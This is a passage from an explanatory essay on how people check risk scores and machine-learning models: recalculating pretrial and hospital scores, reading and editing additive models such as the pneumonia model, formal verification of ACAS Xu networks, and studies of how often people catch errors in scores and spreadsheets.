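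A similar failure occurred in San Francisco, even though the form used there was short and public. The Public Safety Assessment scores defendants on nine factors, including age and criminal history, to advise judges on whether to release them before trial. In July 2017 police arrested 19-year-old Lamonte Mims for possessing a gun and violating the terms of an earlier release. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports that staff at the non-profit that runs the assessment miscounted the days he had spent in jail. According to ABC7 News, the form therefore showed no earlier sentence, although he had served three months. The judge followed the recommendation and released him. Five days later he took part in a robbery in which a photographer, Edward French, was shot dead. The non-profit's head later wrote to the judges that it would not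 have recommended release if the answer had been correct.

The judge had the defendant's criminal record as well as the score, and so had what was needed to check the inputs. The head of the non-profit promised to retrain staff in the various ways that jail sentences can appear on such records, which suggests that somebody had misread the record. A misreading is harder to catch than a typing error, because a second clerk with the same misunderstanding would confirm the wrong answer. Comparing the form with the record also won't catch errors in the record itself.

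It is hard to say how common such errors are. A spokesman for San Francisco's district attorney told NPR, in a report WGBH carried, that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions". More recently, the sheriff's staff reviewed 22 assessments and rated them 98% accurate, above their target of 85%. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) objects that the sample covered only 0.27% of the 8,134 assessments the non-profit completed in 2025.

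The 98% cannot be the share of forms without any error, because 21 correct forms out of 22 would be about 95%. If it is the share of correct entries, the staff found about four errors among 198 entries, and roughly one form in six would contain an error. With so few forms, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 5% of entries, which would mean errors in between one form in 20 and more than one in three.

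### Recalculating the output

To recalculate a score, the checker needs the exact formula, including every cut-off and the table that turns totals into risks. The checker can then find differences between the published rules and what the computer does, but can find wrong inputs only by also going back to the original records.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a five-item scorecard to predict whether a patient will be back within 30 days, and a nurse phones everyone with four points or more. The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(4 − points)). One patient is exactly 75 years old, arrived as an emergency, has been admitted twice in the past year, lives with her husband and takes nine medicines. The clerk typed one earlier admission instead of two, and the programmer wrote "over 75" where the scorecard gives a point for "75 or over".

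| Item | Points if true | By hand, from the patient's file | By hand, from the clerk's form | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency admission | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two or more admissions in the past year | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six or more regular medicines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **3** | **2** |
| **Risk** | | **73%** | **27%** | **12%** |

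A checker who adds up the points from the clerk's form gets 3, while the computer shows 2, so the program has an error. If the computer prints the points for each item, the checker sees at once that the error is in the age item. If it prints only the total, the missing point could belong to age, emergency admission or medicines. The checker can then re-enter the same patient with an age of 76. The totals now agree, which suggests that the error is in the age cut-off.

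This comparison doesn't reveal the clerk's mistake, because the person and the computer both use the same incorrect form. To find it, the checker has to open the patient's file and count the admissions. With both errors corrected, the total rises to 5 and the nurse makes the call.

The chance of finding a mistake also depends on which cases the checker chooses. The programming mistake affects only patients who are exactly 75. If they make up 3% of all patients, a checker who recalculates 20 random cases has a 46% chance of including one, by the same formula as for input errors. A checker who picks patients at and on either side of every cut-off, including patients aged 74, 75 and 76, is certain to find it.

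Checking a model by hand requires its true formula, and COMPAS shows that even a published equation may not be enough. Its guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of five inputs but omits the weights. The equation implies that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this on records from Broward County by looking at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. Those scores would lie on a straight line if the equation were right, but they lay on a curve. For the general reoffending score, the researchers estimate a fall of 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, but only 0.021 per year after about 50.

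The company replied that the guide is an informal description and was never meant as a technical document. Rudin and colleagues cannot confirm their curve without the formula, but if they are right, a lawyer who obtained the weights and followed the guide would calculate a different result than a correctly working computer would. The lawyer would also need to know how the company converts the raw score into a number from 1 to 10, which depends on the scores of other people in the local population.

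The company says every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues point out that the person being scored does not have this access. Severson's draft report from January 2026 still describes the weights as proprietary.

Without the formula, outsiders can notice a strange score but cannot explain it. Rudin and colleagues list people in the Broward County data who had long criminal records but low scores. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery and several counts of violence against police officers, yet had the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk may have left out his record, the program may have miscalculated, or the score may be what the formula is supposed to give.

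### Reading the whole model

A match between the hand calculation and the computer's output shows only that the computer follows the model's rules. Someone who knows the subject and how the data were produced has to read the rules to judge them.

The pneumonia model's rule about asthma, described earlier, was discovered this way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the original project, which ran in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to identify high-risk patients, whom a hospital should admit, and low-risk patients, whom doctors could treat at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the ordinary weighted sum.

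The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. Its rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them, and one was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

The team reasoned that if the rule program had picked up this pattern, the neural networks surely had too. They knew several ways to repair the networks, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else needed repairing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the team chose logistic regression instead. It had also wrongly learned that asthma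 lowers the risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

People found the asthma error in a readable model and inferred that the black-box model shared it. Later accounts sometimes reverse this. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents the finding as an error in a black-box model.

An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if doctors treated them at home, but only 5% die after intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. For asthmatic patients, the records contain only the 5% rate. Developers normally test a model on patients held back from the same records, who were treated in the same way. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients therefore passes the test, while one that predicts 15%, the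 risk that matters when deciding whether to treat them at home, looks badly wrong.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted an additive model with 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, may get help sooner and receive more aggressive treatment. They wanted to investigate this before changing the model.

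In a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains why the 1990s team had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The rule program had produced no rules about these conditions, though he believes the neural network had learned both patterns. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find the faults of another, even when both learned from the same patients. A shorter model gives a reader fewer chances to notice oddities in the data. Someone who relies only on the shorter model is also less exposed to those oddities, because the model has no term for them.

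Other terms raised questions that the readers could not answer from the model alone:

- The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. It turned out that the dataset contained no patients in that range, because staff had recorded normal heart rates as 0. If another hospital typed in a healthy patient's actual rate of 70, the model would have no data on which to base its answer.
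- Risk jumped at about age 67. This might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, or it might be an accident of the sample.
- Risk fell after the age of 100. Very few patients were that old, so Caruana and colleagues think that the fall is probably not real.

A reader also notices mainly the rules that conflict with what they already know. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors would be much less likely to question an equally false rule that fitted their expectations.

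### Editing a term

Once readers agree that a term is wrong, they can change it directly. Caruana and colleagues explain that each curve in an additive model is shifted so that its average over the training patients is zero. Setting the asthma curve to zero therefore removes asthma's effect on the score without changing the average score. A doctor can also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk.

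Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program that lets people do this with a mouse (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). Working with a physician, they used it to set the effect of asthma to zero in the pneumonia model. They call this edit conservative because asthmatic patients may really be at higher risk. In the invented figures above, it would raise a typical asthmatic patient's predicted risk from 5% to about 11%, still below the 15% the patient would face at home.

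The team also raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two extra false alarms among the 5,000 patients they used for checking. But the edit affected only 28 of those patients, mostly women because women live longer, and two extra false alarms is a noticeable change in a group that small. Overall accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether an edit is safe, as it was for the asthma rule, so GAM Changer also shows the results for the affected group alone.

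Zeroing a term is different from deleting the feature and retraining the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining changes the curves of related features. A model retrained without asthma might learn much of the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the dataset. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the opposite remedy of adding the missing feature and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably appear to raise the risk. The missing feature here is presumably how intensively the hospital treated each patient. Adding it addresses the cause of the error, but only works if somebody recorded the treatment. At the time of the decision, the treatment has not happened yet, so the user would have to enter the care that the patient would get at home.

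Editing is easy, which is also its main danger. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists who already worked with additive models to try the program on a model of loan repayment. One worried that anybody behind the model could "just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought it was more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern.

They also disagreed about a curve that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five of the seven found this sensible, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one to make it run in a single direction and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. A third wanted to consult finance experts first, and a fourth left the upward trend alone. All of them could read the curve, so their disagreement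 was about what the model should do. Wang and colleagues' program logs every edit and the reason for it, so the next checker can review both.

### Errors that the model does not show

Checking a model's inputs, arithmetic and rules does not reveal some errors, including those caused by features that nobody recorded. A reader can list the features a model uses and may think of others it should include, but cannot tell from the model how adding them would change its curves. The pneumonia model does not include intensive care, so the doctors had to supply that explanation from their own knowledge of the hospitals.

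Another kind of error comes from the outcome the model learned to predict. Wang and colleagues' physicians also edited a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, based on the records of 26,564 children. They smoothed out a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F because there is no physiological reason for it to be more dangerous than 95°F. But the outcome in the data was whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it. If doctors tended to miss sepsis in some group of children, the model would give that group a low risk, and the curves could still look medically sensible. This distinction is easy to lose, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the vertical axis of the temperature curve as the risk of dying from sepsis.

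A score can also be calculated correctly but used for the wrong decision. Rudin and colleagues write that courts in Broward County have used COMPAS's parole score when deciding whom to release before trial. Recalculating a correct score would not reveal this misuse.

Figures from San Francisco show how much the definition of failure can affect the failure rate. The non-profit counts a client as a failure if a court arraigns them on a new charge or for violating probation or parole, and by that measure 6% of its clients failed in 2025. San Francisco Superior Court counted new arrests instead and found them in 30.5% of cases, though its figure is preliminary and assumes that clients stayed in the programme until their cases ended. A scorecard trained on arraignments and one trained on arrests might list the same items with the same points, so a reader would need the data documentation to know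 which outcome each one predicts.

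## How the work of checking grows with the model

Checking one case takes longer as a model grows, roughly in proportion to the number of entries on the form and steps in the calculation. The work of checking every possible case grows much faster, because each extra yes-or-no item doubles the number of cases.

| Yes-or-no items | Possible cases | Time at one second per case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | about a minute |
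| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days without a break |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 100 (a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels) | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

The 2HELPS2B seizure score has six items, so its 64 possible cases fit on one page. A computer that tests a billion cases a second would need about a second for 30 items, but 40 trillion years for the tiny image. Running a system on every possible input is called exhaustive testing, and some safety regulators accept it for very simple devices. If the system has memory, engineers also have to test every sequence of inputs. Six switches read ten times in a row can produce 64¹⁰ sequences, or about a billion billion.

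### How structure reduces the work

A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, so a person can check it one leaf at a time. Suppose a tree draws on 20 yes-or-no features and asks five questions about each case. It has 32 leaves, and each covers 32,768 of the million or so possible cases. At a minute per leaf, a reader finishes in about half an hour. This advantage shrinks as the tree gets deeper. A tree that asks ten questions has up to 1,024 leaves, which would take about 17 hours to check.

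Scorecards save even more work, because each item adds the same number of points whatever the other answers are. A doctor who decides that an earlier seizure deserves one point in 2HELPS2B has checked that item for all 32 combinations of the other five. Adding an item to a scorecard doubles the number of cases but adds only one line to read. The checker can also find extreme cases without listing the rest. For example, the four items other than an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic discharges add up to 4 points, so a patient with neither of those two findings can't have a predicted risk above 73%.

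The saving is smaller if the model has terms for combinations of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a reader would have to judge each term separately.

A reader also can't find every error in an additive scorecard by checking each line. If two findings are much more dangerous together than their combined points indicate, the scorecard is wrong for patients who have both, even though each line looks sensible. Finding this error requires checking what happened to patients with both.

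### Which questions are quick to answer

People who check a decision often want to know more than whether the arithmetic is right, such as what would have changed the outcome or which facts were enough to decide it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions about different types of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

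Suppose a hospital extends monitoring for every patient who scores 3 or more points on 2HELPS2B. One patient has brief rhythmic discharges (2 points), an earlier seizure (1) and a one-sided pattern (1), so she qualifies with 4 points.

- **Fewest changes:** How many answers would have to be different to reverse the decision? The checker removes the item with the most points first. Without the brief discharges she has only 2 points, so one change is enough.
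- **Checking a reason:** Do some given facts settle the decision, whatever the other answers are? The brief discharges and the earlier seizure do, because they already give 3 points and no item subtracts any.
- **Shortest reason:** What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? No single item gives 3 points, so the answer is two facts.
- **Counting:** If only some answers are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to "yes"? For a patient with an earlier seizure and an EEG that nobody has read yet, the answer is 27 of the 32 possible combinations.

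Barceló and colleagues' results appear below. "Quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method is quick for every model of that type.

| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | quick | quick | hard |
| Checking a reason | quick | quick | hard |
| Shortest reason | hard | quick | harder still |
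| Counting | quick | hard, but quick for small whole-number points | hard |

A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can rejoin, and a linear model compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. Questions about neural networks are the hardest to answer overall, which supports the common view that they are less interpretable. Whether decision diagrams or linear models are easier depends on the question.

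The path to a leaf in a decision tree is a reason for the prediction, but it may not be the shortest one, because it can contain unnecessary facts. Suppose a tree first splits on whether a defendant is under 25, then splits both branches on whether the defendant has more than three prior offences, and predicts arrest if so. For a 30-year-old with five offences, the path includes both age and offences, but the offences alone determine the prediction. To notice this, the checker has to compare the path with other branches. In a large tree, finding the shortest reason may mean trying a vast number of combinations of facts.

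For linear models, counting is hard if the weights can be any numbers. The task is related to the knapsack problem of counting how many sets of objects stay under a weight limit. Small whole-number points make it easy, because a program can add one item at a time and record how many combinations lead to each total. A scorecard with 20 items worth up to 5 points each has at most 101 totals to track, instead of about a million combinations. Rounding the weights therefore makes a model easier to analyse, and its scores easier to add up.

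These results describe how a computer's work grows in the worst case. For a model with six items, even a "hard" question involves only 64 cases. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers tie to human understanding. Their measure also covers only individual decisions, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a whole model.

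### Proof by computer

When a model has too many cases to list and too many parts to read, engineers can use formal verification, in which a program proves that the model has a stated property for every input in a given range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes reasoning through a large neural network by hand as impossible and presents a program to do it instead.

The program works on networks made of ReLU nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One example is a tiny network that takes a number x, computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and subtracts the second from the first. Nobody could test every number, but two cases cover them all. If x is 0 or more, the output is x − 0, and if x is negative, the output is 0 − (−x). The output equals the input in both cases.

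The trouble is that the number of situations doubles with every node. A network with 300 ReLU nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of nodes switched on and off, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids going through most of them:

1. It writes the network as a set of equations and adds the opposite of the desired property, such as "the other aircraft is far away, but the network advises a turn".
2. It looks for numbers that satisfy the equations, and at first lets some nodes break the ReLU rule.
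3. It repairs the broken nodes one at a time.
4. If repairs keep failing for a node, it considers separately what happens when that node is on and when it is off.

If the program finds numbers that satisfy all the conditions, they are a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. If it rules out every possibility, it has proved the property. Katz and colleagues found that the program could ignore many nodes, which made the search at least ten times smaller. In the worst case, though, it still has to check an enormous number of combinations.

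### The ACAS Xu tables

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It was designed as a set of lookup tables. Each row describes a situation, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and gives a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

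Anyone can check one decision by finding its row and comparing the five costs in it, but checking every decision is difficult because there are so many rows. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has a row for every combination of 10 times until the aircraft are at the same height, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft, which makes nearly 90 million rows. Someone who read one row a second without sleeping would need 14 years to read all five tables. Even then, they might not know whether the costs were right, because an optimisation program had calculated them in advance.

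The tables were also too big for the computers on small aircraft, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to imitate them. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that this reduced storage from 2 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and about 13,000 weights. A person with a calculator, taking ten seconds per multiplication, would need about 36 hours to recalculate one decision that takes seconds to look up in the table.

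Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the networks. For example, the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course. The researchers also proved for some inputs that small changes would not alter the advice.

In the original tests, some properties took seconds to check, others took days, and some runs never finished. The same problems now appear in an annual competition for verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs solved all 186 of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winning program took about two seconds on many of them. The property was true in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the programs found an input that violated it.

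A network can have all the proved properties and still be a poor copy of the table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it called for a turn. Some disagreements may be mild, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one. But the proofs concern distant aircraft and imminent collisions, so they do not cover the situations in between, where the choice of turn is most delicate.

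Boniol and colleagues therefore compressed the tables in another way, using decision diagrams that give exactly the same advice. They turned each situation into 30 yes-or-no answers and merged identical parts of the diagram. The diagram for one table had 902,180 nodes, and putting the questions in a better order reduced this to 483,638. That is still far too many to check by hand, but many questions about decision diagrams are quick to answer by computer, so a program can check a property of the whole diagram exactly and list every exception.

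### How far verification has come

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in 2025 on 16 regular sets of problems and nine extra ones. In 2026, 13 programs competed on 24 regular sets and six extra ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, about 94%.

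α,β-CROWN calculates the highest and lowest values that each node could take across a range of inputs, instead of following individual inputs. If the worst possible output is acceptable, the property is proved. If not, the program divides the problem into smaller parts and calculates tighter limits for each, much as RiskSLIM does when it searches for the best scorecard.

The table shows some of its results. A problem counts as solved if the program proves the property or finds a counterexample.

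| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values leave the label unchanged | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 123 of 200 |

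Factors other than size also matter. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain more complicated operations, such as multiplying two values that both depend on the input. The problem sets also differ in difficulty. The transformer set excludes problems that a basic method could solve, so the program's success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is hard to confirm because the designers had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof might go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems, and 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall. A person who relies on a verifier therefore has to trust that it has no bugs.

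The second-place program, Vibecheck, makes this question more pressing. Its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months, and it solved 3,108 regular problems without a penalty. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof checkers already do in mathematics. Even a correct proof may not match the software exactly, because many verifiers assume perfect arithmetic while computers round their results. Rounding can make an input very close to a boundary pass on one machine and fail on another.

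The networks behind today's chatbots are far too large for these methods. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, which means that they may fail to reach an answer, though they should never report a false proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. It proves limits on the behaviour of attention heads, the parts that determine how much each word influences another, in the first two of the model's 12 layers. The proofs for the first layer cover small changes to five sample inputs, but not the text that GPT-2 goes on to write. GPT-3, released in 2020, is about 1,400 times larger than GPT-2.

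### Stating what is correct

Somebody has to state precisely what a model should do before even the fastest verifier can check it. For ACAS Xu, engineers can define "far away" as a distance in feet. Seshia and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what a person looks like in a photograph.

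Researchers often prove something easier to state, such as that the network gives an image the same label when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. This is useful against some attacks, but it does not prove that the network recognises images correctly. The two vision transformers in the competition label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Networks that process language are harder still to check. One set of competition problems uses small networks that detect whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human, or asking for medical advice. The networks should recognise a question however the user words it. To state this mathematically, the designers generated rewordings of each question, converted each into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier checks every point in the box, but some points may not correspond to any real sentence, and a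 rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside it. The best programs solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662, though a counterexample may not correspond to a question a user could type that the network misclassifies.

A person reading a small model can recognise an error like the pneumonia model's asthma rule without looking for it or defining correct behaviour in advance. A verifier could test whether a network ever predicts a lower risk for a patient with asthma than for an otherwise identical patient without it, but somebody would first have to think of that test.

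## Whether people find the errors

A person reading a small model can spot a bad rule, but can also miss it. Experiments, hospital records and spreadsheet audits give some idea of how often people notice visible errors.

### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on whether seeing inside a simple model helps people use it. Online workers in the United States estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a model's prediction. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bedrooms. Some had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. Some could see the model's weights, while the rest saw only its prediction. The researchers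 built the models to give identical rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

The two-feature model is simple enough to work out in one's head:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model explains 82% of the variation in prices, but it ignores bedrooms, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. The researchers included two of these at the end of the first experiment. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the model priced at about $1.2 million. The other was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced at about $1.5 million.

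For each apartment, the participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the prediction | Gap between own estimate and prediction | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
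| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short visible formula was by far the easiest to simulate. People found the model harder to simulate when they saw eight weights than when they saw none, even though anyone with a calculator could have worked out the prediction exactly. Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to use it better. The model's average error on these apartments was about $180,000, so every group would have done better by copying its predictions.

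Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the invented three-bathroom apartment than those who couldn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003) and appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth. People who saw the weights also made worse estimates for the real two-bathroom apartment than people who didn't, and people who had no model made the best estimates.

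### Why visible weights got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. A screen full of numbers may distract people from the apartment itself, and people may stick too closely to a number they have just produced. Participants who could see the formula had worked out a price of around $1.5 million for the odd apartment, and that figure was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the formula tended to guess lower, because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

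In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. It is hard to tell which change mattered, because participants had looked at each apartment on its own and also did not guess the model's prediction.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step for everyone and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives their average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

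| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.50 million | $1.10 million |
| Weights visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the model's weights lowered its price estimate by about $70,000, while people who didn't see them lowered it by about $180,000. With a warning, both groups lowered it by more than $200,000, and the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. Distraction is the more likely explanation for the gap without a warning, since nobody had guessed the model's prediction beforehand. Nobody knows how large the correction should have been, because these apartments never sold.

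Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they studied members of the public, one kind of model and one task. Participants earned a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, with nothing extra for accuracy, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. Most importantly, the model had no bugs, and its formula worked for ordinary apartments. The experiments therefore test whether people notice that a reasonable rule doesn't fit an unusual case. They are much weaker evidence about whether people notice mistyped inputs or misplaced cut-offs.

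### Studying a model before using it

The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartments after reading the formula and noticing that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the home. Many participants saw the same formula, but they were busy pricing one apartment after another, while the researchers were looking for places where it would fail.

The successes described earlier fit this pattern. The doctors and data scientists who found the asthma rule and the missing heart rates in the pneumonia model were going through its terms one by one, as were the physicians who smoothed the temperature curve in the sepsis model. These cases are strong evidence that experts can find serious errors in a readable model, but poor evidence of how often they do, because there was no comparison group and nobody knows how many errors the experts missed.

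The San Francisco sheriff's staff who recently graded 22 pretrial scorecards were also auditing finished scores, with no defendant waiting for a decision.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them. Developers could still publish the model. For example, a hospital could have specialists study every line of a scorecard before adopting it, then show nurses only the items and the total unless they ask for more.

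### Mistakes in hand-calculated scores

A person can check a score by recalculating it only if they get the calculation right. Hospital wards provide plenty of evidence on how often people do. Many hospitals use an early warning score, which gives points for vital signs that are far from normal. Staff are meant to call for help when the total is high.

Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, reviewed the paper charts of 200 surgical patients in Oxford, which held 16,795 sets of observations. For each set, staff had to look up the points for five vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, and add them up. A total of 4 or more, or 3 points for any single sign, should have triggered an alert.

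Of the 13,079 complete sets, 16.9% contained a mistake. In about 96% of those, staff had given at least one vital sign the wrong number of points, so faulty addition was rarely the only problem. If the five look-ups were independent, staff got about 3.5% of them wrong. Of all the sets that should have triggered an alert, including incomplete ones, a third (515 of 1,554) had no alerting score on the chart.

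Mistakes were concentrated where they did the most harm, when a patient's score rose from zero. Staff got only 3% of the sets wrong while the score stayed at zero, but 55% of the first sets after a run of zeros. Scores above zero are harder in general, but staff got only 28% wrong in stable runs of such scores. Staff seem to have come to expect another zero and missed the first sign that the patient was getting worse.

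Some of the "errors" may have been good judgement. When staff missed an alert in a complete set of readings, the next set correctly showed no alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% when staff had scored the alert correctly. Clifton and colleagues conclude that the staff were using information that the score leaves out. Part of this pattern may also arise because a patient who only just reaches 4 points is easy to mis-score and likely to fall below 4 by the next reading.

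Other studies found similar or higher error rates. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of research on deteriorating patients, cites a study by Kolic, Crane and colleagues (2015), *Factors affecting response to National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, in which staff miscalculated the score of 18.9% of patients. The review also describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses calculated a related score correctly. Vital signs can also be measured incorrectly. In *A smart all-in-one device to measure vital signs in admitted patients*, scores based on nurses' measurements differed by at least two points from scores based on reference instruments in about a quarter of cases.

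*Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards* describes a South African trial in which no nurse calculated a total score, despite training. The charts recorded no response to 121 of the 128 readings that nurses should have reported.

These error rates limit how useful it is to check a computer's arithmetic by hand. Suppose a program miscalculates one score in 1,000, and a nurse who recalculates all 1,000 gets 17% wrong. Their results will differ about 170 times, almost always because of the nurse's mistake. A checker therefore has to redo the sum each time the results differ before blaming the program, and may well stop looking after a few dozen false alarms.

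It often makes more sense to have a computer calculate the scores and people check a sample of them. In *AutoPEWS*, a hospital's audits of children's charts found that the nurses' scores often didn't match the vital signs they were based on. Automating the calculation made the scores more accurate. The auditors could find the mistakes only because the score was simple enough to recalculate, but they found them long after the nurses had acted on the scores.

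The San Francisco case described earlier involved the same kind of mistake. Staff miscounted a defendant's time in jail, which was the last of the form's nine questions, and the court released him five days before a killing. ABC7 News reports that the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all met with the staff and seen his score. According to KPBS (2017), the defendant was still on probation after an arrest the previous November for breaking into cars. The mistake went uncorrected even though the form took only a minute to read and the prosecutor had good reason to challenge a low score.

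### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets provide more evidence, because anyone who opens one can usually click on a cell and read its formula. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines the results of inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use. Commercial auditors did most of the inspections, spending several days on each spreadsheet. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets.

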